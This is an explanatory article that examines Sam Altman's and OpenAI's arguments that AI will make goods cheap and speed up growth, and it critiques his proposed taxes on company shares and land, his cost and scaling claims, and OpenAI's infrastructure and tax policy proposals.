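# OpenAI's leaders on AI as an engine of growth and abundance

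## 2021: Altman's case that AI makes goods cheap and that taxes on wealth should share the gains

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a for-profit arm to pay for larger-scale research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission has always been to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. Altman has been chief executive since 2019, apart from a brief removal in 2023, and also sits on the Foundation's board.

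Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2025 Altman used the term more loosely, for a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. Altman hopes these systems will lead to what he calls abundance, a state in which intelligence and energy, and so most goods, are cheap and plentiful.

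Altman (2021) set out the economic side of this hope in *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March 2021, about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that AI would create enormous wealth, that most of it would go to the owners of companies and land, and that the United States should tax those two assets and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen.

### From cheap labour to cheap goods

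Altman argues that as software that can think and learn takes over more of the work people are now paid for, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero. Goods will get cheaper too, because labour is the main cost at many points in a supply chain. He gives the example of robots that use solar power to build a house on land the owner already has, from materials they mine and refine on site. The house would cost roughly as much as renting the robots, which should be cheap if other robots built them. He expects something similar from AI doctors and AI teachers. The machines would also help people design smarter machines, which would speed up the whole process.

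Altman also predicts that most people will end up worse off than they are today if policy does not change. This can happen even as goods get cheaper, because wages can fall further than prices. If a good sells for $100, of which $60 goes to wages and $40 to materials, land and energy, a 90% fall in wages lowers the price to $46. Someone who lives on income from capital can then buy more than twice as much as before, while a worker on a tenth of the old wage can buy about a fifth as much. Economists mostly agree that automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, though not on the size of the shift. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) treats both the older automation of routine tasks and the newer automation of cognitive ones as having this effect.

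The essay's title comes from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys has doubled roughly every two years since the early days of the chip industry. Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years too. At that rate, a rent of $3,200 a month would fall to $100 after ten years and to about $3 after twenty.

Altman put the claim much more narrowly the following year, when GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, invited him to discuss the essay with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. The economist Anton Korinek chaired the discussion. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman says that the cost of *intelligence* will halve every two years, or every 18 months in some versions of the law. In the example above, even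 free labour would leave a price of $40 unless materials, land and energy also got cheaper. Altman's house example avoids this difficulty because the owner already has the land. But his essay predicts that land will roughly double in value within a decade, partly because its supply is fixed.

Korinek raised Baumol's cost disease as a further obstacle. Services whose productivity barely grows become relatively more expensive because they compete for workers with industries whose productivity does grow. Gale's example was the haircut, which takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. He expected health care and education to improve more slowly than computing because they involve so much human contact. Altman himself notes that American prices for both, and for housing, have climbed while televisions and computers got cheaper. His answer is AI doctors and AI teachers, and that would be a good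 answer if patients and parents accepted them. But the cost disease would persist wherever people still wanted a human to provide the service, and when Korinek asked what jobs would remain, Altman said there would be a big class of areas in which people want a connection to another human.

Gale did not take the slogan literally. He said Altman could claim victory if productivity in half of the economy doubled every four years. He was right to be generous, because that would raise growth across the whole economy to about 9% a year even if the other half did not grow. He worried more about speed. If driverless cars arrived overnight, every driver would lose work at once, but if they arrived over many years, drivers would move into other jobs. Altman had said earlier in the conversation that OpenAI favours continuous deployment and a roughly constant rate of change for much the same reason.

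Altman gave dates for the first steps in his argument. He predicted that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, by March 2026, and do assembly-line work by 2031. The first forecast came true, and chatbots now do both for a very large public. OpenAI itself offers a product called ChatGPT Health. That result supports the claim that software can do the work. But law and medicine will get cheaper only if firms, hospitals and licensing bodies also let software do it and pass on the savings, and Altman writes little about that.

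### Growth, inclusion and who pays

Altman thinks a stable economic system needs both growth and inclusivity. Without much growth, one person's gain is another's loss, so voters try to take money from each other, and distrust and polarisation follow. When growth is fast, these fights matter less because it is easier for everyone to gain. By inclusivity, he means that everyone has a reasonable opportunity to get the resources for the life they want. He considers this fair, and also necessary, because a society that does not give people enough chance to advance will not last. He accepts some inequality as a consequence of capitalism's incentives.

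Altman calls making total wealth as large as possible "more good" and dividing it as fairly as possible "less bad", and he thinks society does much better when it concentrates on "more good". Either can raise living standards once, he argues, but only growth keeps raising them. This ranking fits a little awkwardly with his plan for dividing wealth. He connects the two through ownership, because he expects people who own part of the economy to want it to grow. He adds that government will still have to balance the desire for higher share prices against concerns such as human rights and the environment.

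In Altman's account, income tax cannot share the gains because wages are the part of the economy that shrinks. Gale agreed, saying that the American income tax had been moving toward labour and away from capital, so raising it would mostly mean taxing work. Korinek later formalised the point with Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. Altman's premise that taxation has to shift away from wages as income does has held up well, but what to tax instead is more contentious.

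### The American Equity Fund

Altman offered his plan "in the spirit of a conversation starter". Companies above a valuation he does not specify would each year give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, most easily by issuing new ones. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual distribution of shares and dollars to use however they liked. Nobody could sell or borrow against future distributions, and a constitutional amendment would limit the range of the tax so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. The rates would rise gradually, reaching 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% after the law passed.

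The land tax goes back to Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s. Land becomes valuable largely through what other people do around it, such as running trains, opening restaurants and hiring staff, and Altman thinks it fair for society to get some of that value back. Economists like the tax because the supply of land is fixed, so taxing it doesn't discourage anyone from producing anything. Korinek and Lockwood caution, however, that it can raise only limited revenue in the current economy. According to *Open Thread 290* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Altman provided the pre-seed funding for ValueBase, a company that helps governments implement land value taxes.

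To estimate how much each person would get, Altman (2021) starts with $50 trillion in American companies and $30 trillion in private land, assumes that both double in ten years, and subtracts 15% because the tax would make these assets less attractive to own.

| | Companies | Private land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
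| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| 2.5% of that, each year | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| For each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Altman rounds the result to $13,500. About $8,500 of it would be paid in shares, so a household that needed the money for rent would have to sell most of its ownership stake.

The $13,500 figure does not depend on an AI boom in the stock market. It assumes that company values double in a decade, which is growth of about 7% a year, the rate Altman gives as the average of the past century. For land, he does assume somewhat faster growth than the historical rate because of AI. If AI doubled company values once more, each adult would get another $8,500 a year. If prices fell to 1/32 of today's level, $13,500 would buy what $432,000 buys today, so most of the promised comfort comes from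 the price forecast rather than the tax.

Some of Altman's assumptions are generous, though. He counts all American companies, while his tax covers only the large ones. He also assumes the full rate will be in force after ten years, which requires GDP to grow 50% in that time, or about 4.1% a year. The 50% rise he cites from recent history took 13 years, or about 3.2% a year. At that slower pace, the full payment would come later than he says.

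Altman's weakest number is his estimate that the tax would lower asset prices by 15%. Four months after his essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) proposed a much smaller tax of the same kind in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*. Large companies in the G20 countries would owe 0.2% of their market value a year, payable in new shares. Saez and Zucman expect share prices to drop as soon as the law passes, because buyers will pay less for an asset that is taxed every year. If investors discount the future at 4% a year, a 0.2% tax lowers prices by about 5%. By the same reasoning, Altman's 2.5% tax would lower them by about 38%, because an asset would have to earn 6.5% before tax to leave 4% after it, and 4 divided by 6.5 is 0.62. The payout would shrink to about $9,850. Altman says the losses would take only a few years to recover. At 7% growth, a fall of 15% does take a little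 over two years, but a fall of 38% takes seven. To get his 15%, investors would have to discount at around 14%, which is hard to believe of the whole stock market. The 4% is only an illustration, and a gradual start would reduce the initial drop, but pension funds would still raise this objection with legislators.

### Escaping the tax

Altman concedes several weaknesses, beginning with companies that move abroad. He suggests a simple test based on the percentage of a company's revenue that comes from America. When a questioner in the GovAI discussion asked how that would work for a company like Alphabet, he replied that companies already have to report revenue by region. He hoped the whole world would eventually adopt one rate, but said this was probably a pipe dream. Gale thought the international problem could be solved because the United States already taxes foreign corporations on their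 American income. Saez and Zucman propose a workable rule under which a company that lists in a tax haven pays in proportion to its sales in the countries that levy the tax. At Altman's rate, a company with 60% of its sales in America would owe 1.5% of its value.

A tax on listed companies alone would reward companies for staying private. Altman would therefore let private companies with revenue above $1 billion accrue the tax in shares for a limited number of years until they go public. Those that stay private for long would settle it in cash. OpenAI is now such a company. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, puts its value in June 2026 at $850 billion, and Altman said in September that it would not go public that year, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. At the full rate in Altman's plan, OpenAI would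 owe about $21 billion a year, or $85 for each adult. Saez and Zucman would let such companies pay in shares straight away. This also avoids disputes over what a private company is worth, because a fixed percentage of the shares is the same percentage of the company at any valuation.

Altman leaves unsolved the problem he calls larger, which is that the tax would encourage companies to pay cash out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. Cash paid out no longer counts toward a company's market value, while reinvested cash is taxed every year. A tax meant to share the gains from growth would therefore give companies a reason to grow less. Saez and Zucman note that a tax on shares would also encourage borrowing, since debt escapes it, and suggest taxing corporate bonds as well. Both incentives are small at a rate of 0.2% but more than twelve times as strong at 2.5%.

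Land has no daily price, so someone has to estimate its value. Altman proposes using either federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property. If too many sale prices in a district differed greatly from the official values, the district would reassess everything. If it proved too hard to value land separately from the buildings on it, he would tax both at a lower rate. That would give up part of the appeal of George's idea, because a tax on buildings discourages building.

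Gale loved the spirit of the plan and called companies and land good targets, but he had doubts about administration and avoidance. He said that if only some forms of wealth were taxed, people would move their money into others, such as bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If every form were taxed, officials would have to value things that nobody trades, every year and for every person. Altman answered that his tax would be far easier to run than one on individuals because a company has a share price, and that he did not much mind people buying yachts, since yachts do not compound in value. A better reply would have been that the company owes the tax whoever holds its shares, so an investor cannot escape it by selling them to buy gold, because buyers will pay less for shares in a taxed company. Gale's objection about avoidance applies more strongly to the firms themselves, which can change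 how they raise and spend money.

Wealth may not be the right thing to tax. Gale suggested a consumption tax as a substitute for a wealth tax, and said that a value-added tax combined with a universal basic income can be more progressive than the income tax. Korinek and Lockwood also put consumption taxes first while people are still the main consumers. They would largely spare the normal return on capital, which is the return needed to get someone to invest, and heavily tax profits above that level, such as those of a monopoly. A tax on market value would fall on both. Altman's 2.5% tax would take half the return on an asset that earns 5% a year. Korinek and Lockwood's view changes for a much later stage, in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes. For that stage, a simple version of their model yields an annual tax on AI capital equal to the rate at which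 people discount the future, around 4%. Altman's tax may suit that stage better than the one in which he wanted to introduce it.

His preference for shares over cash has found more support. Korinek and Lockwood argue that public stakes in companies work as insurance, because they pay modestly if AI stalls and well if it transforms the economy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a later proposal, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, for equity taxes that would give the public ownership in generative AI firms. There are many competing proposals, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists taxes on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and the use of AI models. OpenAI itself returned to the idea of shared ownership in April 2026, in a policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund. Fortune (2026) called the fund the paper's most radical proposal.

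### Owners, workers and everyone else

Gale thought it made little difference in the short run whether people received shares or money, though people are more likely to save shares, which over ten or twenty years could build up assets among the many Americans who have none. Altman thought it mattered a great deal. He said that people given $3,000 resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon rises 25%, but are delighted if they were given a share of Amazon instead. Neither offered evidence on how people would behave, and the plan leaves everyone free to sell their shares.

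The economist Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the contribution problem, which is that social solidarity rests partly on a feeling that everyone contributes, and a payment to all does nothing to support that feeling. Altman agreed, and said that a basic income was only half the solution. He expected people to find new occupations that others would value but that would not be economically necessary in today's sense. Another questioner asked about poorer countries, many of which caught up by supplying the cheap labour that AI would make redundant. Altman's first instinct was that low-wage countries would benefit most, though he said he had not thought about it in depth. He agreed that redistribution would eventually need a global solution, but the American Equity Fund would pay only Americans. He told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said that his economic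 and policy ones were "probably bad".

Altman does not discuss accidents in the essay, or misaligned AI, meaning systems that fail to act on what people want. He says the good outcome depends on society managing the revolution responsibly, but the only management he describes is taxation. He did address alignment in the GovAI discussion, where he said that releasing AI gradually would help people learn how to align it well before anyone built an AGI. When the economist Phil Trammell asked whether AI might be less like the radio and more like the atomic bomb, where it matters who gets there first, Altman said that he spent an order of magnitude more time on that issue than on economic questions.

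## 2024 to 2025: three essays on why growth should speed up

Altman's 2021 essay was mostly about who would gain once AI made labour cheap. In three later, shorter essays on his blog, he tried to explain why AI should keep getting better and cheaper, and why that should speed up growth.

### The Intelligence Age

Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. He explains recent progress in AI in three words, "deep learning worked". Deep learning means training large networks of simple artificial neurons on data until they pick up patterns that nobody programmed in. Altman adds that the results improve predictably as developers use more data and more compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. His economic argument depends on this predictability. He thinks an AI company that doubles its research budget can expect a better model, whereas a drug company that does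 the same may still find nothing.

Many technical experts disagreed, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia*. They thought that solving the remaining problems would take other methods as well as scale. Both sides turned out to be partly right, because progress continued but a good part of it came from a new method. In the same month as the essay, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then, the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have gained only 6 points a year.

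Altman thinks it possible that superintelligence will arrive in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculates that 2,000 days would mean early 2030 and 5,000 days would mean mid-2038. Altman also says it may take longer, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler points out in *An AI Call to Arms* that this more or less removes any firm date.

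The essay's main addition to the 2021 argument is a warning about supply. Altman writes that AI will reach everyone only if compute becomes cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of chips and energy. Without enough infrastructure, he warns, people would fight wars over AI and it would become "mostly a tool for rich people". He offers no argument for the prediction about wars, but the one about rich people follows from ordinary economics, because the highest bidders get served when demand exceeds capacity. Siegler read the essay as a call to governments, timed for the United Nations General Assembly, and OpenAI made formal requests of that kind a few months later. When the essay appeared, the company was also raising at least $6 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion. Axios noted that this gave Altman plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become.

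### Three Observations

Altman's claims became easier to check in February 2025, when he published *Three Observations*. He makes one claim about what determines a model's intelligence, one about cost and one about value.

He first says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement, whether from $100 million to $1 billion or from $1 billion to $10 billion. The evidence roughly fits. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at its rival Anthropic. Better algorithms also contributed to the gains, so this is not a clean test.

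On its own, the logarithmic relationship is bad for investors, because each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. But Altman argues that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

Suppose that intelligence is ln R, where R is resources, and that value grows exponentially with intelligence at a rate k. Value is then exp(k × ln R), which equals R to the power k.

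| k | Doubling resources multiplies value by | Ten times the resources multiplies value by | Return on each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | Falls |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | Rises |

If value really is super-exponential, k rises as AI gets smarter, and returns on further spending start to increase only once k passes 1. Altman's case for investment depends most on the claim that value is super-exponential, but he gives that claim the least support. He provides no data on k and does not say how he measures intelligence or value.

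He could have relied on a weaker claim, because falling costs can also justify rising investment. If a dollar buys A units of resources, the best level of spending maximises (A × spending)^k minus spending. For k below 1, that level grows in proportion to A^(k/(1−k)). If A rises tenfold a year and k is only one third, it still rises about 3.2-fold a year. That is close to the growth of OpenAI's compute spending, so the investment boom does not show that k is above 1. With a k this low, though, investment would stop growing once costs stopped falling.

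Altman illustrates the value of AI with a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks that take up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asks readers to imagine a million such agents, in every field of knowledge work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

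### How fast AI gets cheaper

Altman's easiest claim to test is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Moore's law, which he takes as a doubling every 18 months, works out to about 1.6-fold a year. Over five years, costs would fall 10-fold under Moore's law and 100,000-fold at Altman's rate.

His example is that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word, and developers pay separately for the tokens they send and receive. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists all the models needed to check the comparison, and Microsoft, which also sold access to GPT-4, charged the same price for it in April 2023.

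| Model | Released | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens received | Times cheaper than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 150 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a customer sends four tokens for every one received. On that assumption, GPT-4o mini is exactly 150 times cheaper than GPT-4, but GPT-4o, the model Altman names, is only about 5 times cheaper. He seems to have named the wrong model.

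It is less clear whether GPT-4o mini offers the same level of AI as GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) calls it a small model but reports that it beat GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. People can prefer an answer for its style, so a model that wins these votes may still do worse on hard problems. The price fell about fourfold a year if GPT-4o is the right model to compare with GPT-4, and more than fortyfold a year if GPT-4o mini is.

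Better measurements of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely, but Altman's tenfold a year is a fair round number. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost fell 13-fold a year overall, 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the annual fall was about 24-fold on one maths benchmark and 3-fold on another.

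Useful work differs from a benchmark score because it often includes failed attempts and a person's time to check the result. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses. If much of it did, some of the fall could reverse.

The price of the best models has fallen much more slowly than this. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received for GPT-6 Astra, a top model of 2026. For the same mix of tokens, that is half the price of GPT-4 in 2023. The newer model is far better, but a firm that always needs the newest one should not expect its bill to fall tenfold a year.

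Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This matters for the boldest prediction in *Three Observations*, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. If its cost fell tenfold a year for a decade, AI would become ten billion times cheaper, enough to cover the world's population of a little over eight billion. The prediction therefore works if that rate holds and a person in 2025 could already afford AI equal to one human mind. At 4.7-fold a year, the same money would buy the equivalent of about five million minds in 2035.

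### The Gentle Singularity

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". The singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Altman expects it to feel manageable because people will get used to each advance before the next one arrives. He describes three feedback loops that should speed up progress.

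Altman's argument relies most on AI speeding up AI research. AI helps people find better algorithms and chips, which produce better AI, which speeds up research again. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do this research itself. Altman calls the present stage, in which people use AI as a tool, a "larval version" of it. He says scientists already report being two or three times more productive, but people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them. The loop also does not have to accelerate. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last but makes researchers only 50% faster, each step takes a third longer than the last.

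Another feedback loop is financial. AI products create economic value, which pays for data centres that run more powerful AI. This can continue only while revenue or outside investment keeps up with spending, which would be 243 times as high after five years if it tripled every year.

The remaining loop is physical. Altman imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that these robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. How much this matters would depend on how quickly the robots double in number. A million robots would become a billion in ten years if they doubled every year, but in fifty if they doubled every five years. Altman gives no doubling time, even though his promise of cheap goods depends more on this loop than on the other two, because building things like houses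 takes physical work as well as better software.

Altman thinks that as robots and software take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.003 cents, so someone who asked 100 questions a day would use about $1.24 of electricity a year. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o costs half a cent at OpenAI's list price, roughly 150 times as much as the electricity for an average query. Chips, buildings, staff, research and profit account for the difference, and automation would have to remove nearly all of it. Long tasks by AI agents use much more energy than a single query.

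In September 2024 Altman told Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration and not meant literally. Nine months later he called it "well within grasp". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the phrase famous in 1954 when he predicted that electricity would one day be too cheap to meter, which has not happened.

Altman also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. He was right, because AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics that year. This removes one of the older doubts about his argument, that AI could only rearrange what people already knew. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof without building anything, while a new drug or battery needs experiments, which take time however clever the idea is. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research and development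 will have advanced proportionally less than digital research and development by 2030.

Altman became more open over these nine months about who might lose from AI. In 2024 he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. In February 2025 he warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. By June he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to get richer so quickly that people could consider policies they never could before.

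Altman ends by proposing two steps. The first is to solve alignment, which for him includes making AI serve what people want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but bad at serving their longer-term interests. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He does not say how to solve alignment or what to do if nobody manages it.

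### What stays scarce

Altman calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress, and says that with plenty of both, and good governance, we could in theory have anything else. The main economic objection is that whatever remains scarce will hold growth back. If the things that take up 60% of a household's budget became free and everything else cost the same as before, the household's money would go 2.5 times as far. For it to go ten times as far, the things that take up 90% of the budget would have to become free.

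If this took ten years, living standards would still rise by almost 10% a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries. But the rise would then stop unless the remaining 40% got cheaper too. The objection therefore points to a limit on how far cheap intelligence can take growth, and is a weaker argument that growth will not speed up at all. Altman's robots are meant to make the physical part of that 40% cheap as well. They would do little to lower rents where land is scarce, or the price of services that people want from another person.

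Economists' estimates of the gains vary widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a low one in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the decade.

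Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used a similar method in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) and got a far higher number. They had the company's model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person without AI. The estimated time saving was typically about 80%. They calculated that output per hour would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if the whole American economy adopted such models over ten years.

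Both numbers have obvious problems. Acemoglu relied on 2023 judgments about which tasks AI could help with, and AI can now help with many more. Tamkin and McCrory left out the time people spend checking and fixing the results after the conversation ends, and they work for a company that sells AI. Neither calculation includes Altman's feedback loops, since both deal with models that already existed. Both are estimates of what AI might add without an acceleration, and even the higher one is far below what Altman has in mind.

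In *Three Observations*, Altman concedes part of the point about scarcity. He expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, but says the prices of luxury goods and a few inherently limited resources, such as land, may rise even more dramatically. A family that rents in an expensive city could lose more from rising land prices than it gains from cheaper goods.

AI has already made smartphones more expensive. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chips as phones, and the market research firm IDC says that long-term supply agreements and AI orders now absorb about half of all memory capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). In August 2026, IDC analysts forecast that the average smartphone would cost $581 that year, up 27.6% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December, IDC forecast that the average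 would rise another 16.5% to $682 in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Together, the two forecasts imply a rise of about half in two years. Part of the rise may be due to makers selling fewer cheap phones, so the price of any particular phone could rise less.

The phone shortage fits quite well with Altman's 2024 warning about too little infrastructure. It differs from a shortage of land because companies can build more memory factories. Faisal reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028.

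## 2025 to 2026: what OpenAI asked governments to do

OpenAI (2025) released its Economic Blueprint on 13 January, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House and less than four months after Altman warned that a shortage of chips and energy would leave AI to the rich. The Blueprint proposed ways for Washington to prevent such a shortage. Fifteen months later, the company published a second list of proposals, which focused much more on sharing the wealth.

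### The race with China

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, wrote the foreword to the Blueprint, published in full as *AI in America*. The company argues that chips, data, energy and talent will decide a race with China. It says that $175 billion in global funds is waiting to be invested in AI projects and will go to Chinese-backed ones if the United States does not attract it.

The $175 billion figure comes from *Infrastructure is Destiny*, a paper OpenAI published in autumn 2024. A footnote shows that the company added up money in general infrastructure funds, which invest in energy, telecommunications and utilities. Their managers could just as well buy a Spanish wind farm or an Indian phone network, so OpenAI was wrong to write that there is "no third option". The sum is also small for the purpose, since it would not pay for two 5-gigawatt data centres, which OpenAI estimates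 cost $100 billion each.

OpenAI made a better case in September 2025 with *Electrons Are Destiny*, which says that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. Most of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their capacity, but the gap is still large. OpenAI asked for faster permits and for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

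OpenAI argues for light rules by citing Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of any car with a flag and limited the car to 4 miles per hour. OpenAI says the Act stunted the British car industry, while American officials built roads and let theirs grow. Parliament wrote the Act for steam engines, twenty years before Karl Benz built his first car, and exempted light cars in 1896. Still, the example is a fair warning that a rule written for one technology can hold back a later one.

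The American side of the comparison supports OpenAI's case less. Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards that carmakers must obey, and states may not set different ones. OpenAI asked for similar protection from state rules, but in return for voluntary testing.

### What the Blueprint asked for

Most of OpenAI's requests were about building infrastructure. It wanted local, state and federal governments to create AI Economic Zones, where solar farms, wind farms and nuclear reactors would get permits much faster. It wanted allied countries to sign a compact that would give AI projects easier access to capital and supply chains and set some common security standards. OpenAI also thought private markets might not pay for all the infrastructure AI needs, so it asked the federal government to promise in advance to buy some of the output, and to improve the projects' credit so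 that they could borrow more cheaply. If demand for AI keeps growing, credit support can cost taxpayers little, and the projects' owners keep most of the profit. If demand disappoints, taxpayers bear part of the loss.

OpenAI also asked the government to ensure that AI can learn from publicly available information "just like humans do". Authors and news publishers were already suing the company for training on their work.

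On safety, OpenAI proposed that companies building large language models could volunteer to work with the government to design and run tests and share what they learn. In return, federal law would override state rules on risks that national security agencies handle, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is narrower than a ban on all state AI laws, but the proposal includes no penalty for a model that does badly on the tests, and states could no longer impose one for those risks.

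Nearly all of these requests would directly help OpenAI, which needs power, credit and training data and wants to avoid different rules in each state. Users could also gain if cheaper compute lowered prices. A few requests would place obligations on the company. AI companies would have to give public universities meaningful amounts of compute, and OpenAI said developers should attach data to all AI-generated images, audio and video showing where they came from.

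The Blueprint contains nothing like the taxes on companies and land that Altman proposed in 2021. Lehane writes that shared prosperity is "as near and measurable as the new jobs and growth" that will come from construction.

### The jobs in a data centre

OpenAI had estimated those jobs in *Infrastructure is Destiny*, for one 5-gigawatt data centre in each of twelve states. In Texas, building one would create or support 44,340 jobs and add $7.1 billion to GDP. Running it would support 48,279 jobs and add $20.4 billion a year. About 4,000 of those jobs would be at the data centre itself.

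OpenAI used IMPLAN's input-output model, which traces spending from a project to its suppliers, and from workers to the businesses where they spend their wages. OpenAI says its totals are intentionally low because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. It also sensibly left computer equipment out of the construction figures, since much of the money spent on it would leave the state.

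The totals may be too high, though. Models of this kind usually assume that the workers and materials would otherwise be idle. If an electrician leaves another building site in Texas to work on the data centre, the model counts an additional job even though the electrician already had one. The yearly GDP figure also depends on OpenAI's own estimate that the data centre would earn $40 billion a year, so most of it disappears if the AI does not sell.

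Even if every number is right, spending $100 billion to create 48,279 lasting jobs is a lot, at about $2 million per job. Workers would receive $4.2 billion of the $20.4 billion, or about a fifth, whereas labour gets more than half of income across the American economy. OpenAI's estimate therefore fits Altman's 2021 prediction that most of the gains from AI would go to owners, and it makes the missing taxes more noticeable.

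### Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age

OpenAI returned to the question of how to share AI's gains in a 13-page paper on 6 April 2026. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced the paper as a set of "intentionally early and exploratory" ideas, which it said were needed because small updates to existing policy would not be enough on the way to superintelligence. The paper concedes that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", a passage quoted in the paper's wiki entry, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

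The tax proposals follow Altman's 2021 argument for shifting taxes away from wages. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the options: higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps taxes related to automated labour. According to the German AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI wants this money to keep programmes such as Social Security funded. Social Security gets most of its money from a tax on wages, so it could run short even if total tax revenue held up.

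OpenAI proposes trials of a 32-hour, four-day week at full pay. NDTV quotes the condition that output and service levels stay constant. To meet it, someone who now works 40 hours would have to produce 25% more per hour, and would take the whole gain as free time. After the trials, employers could make the shorter week permanent or let staff bank the saved hours as paid leave.

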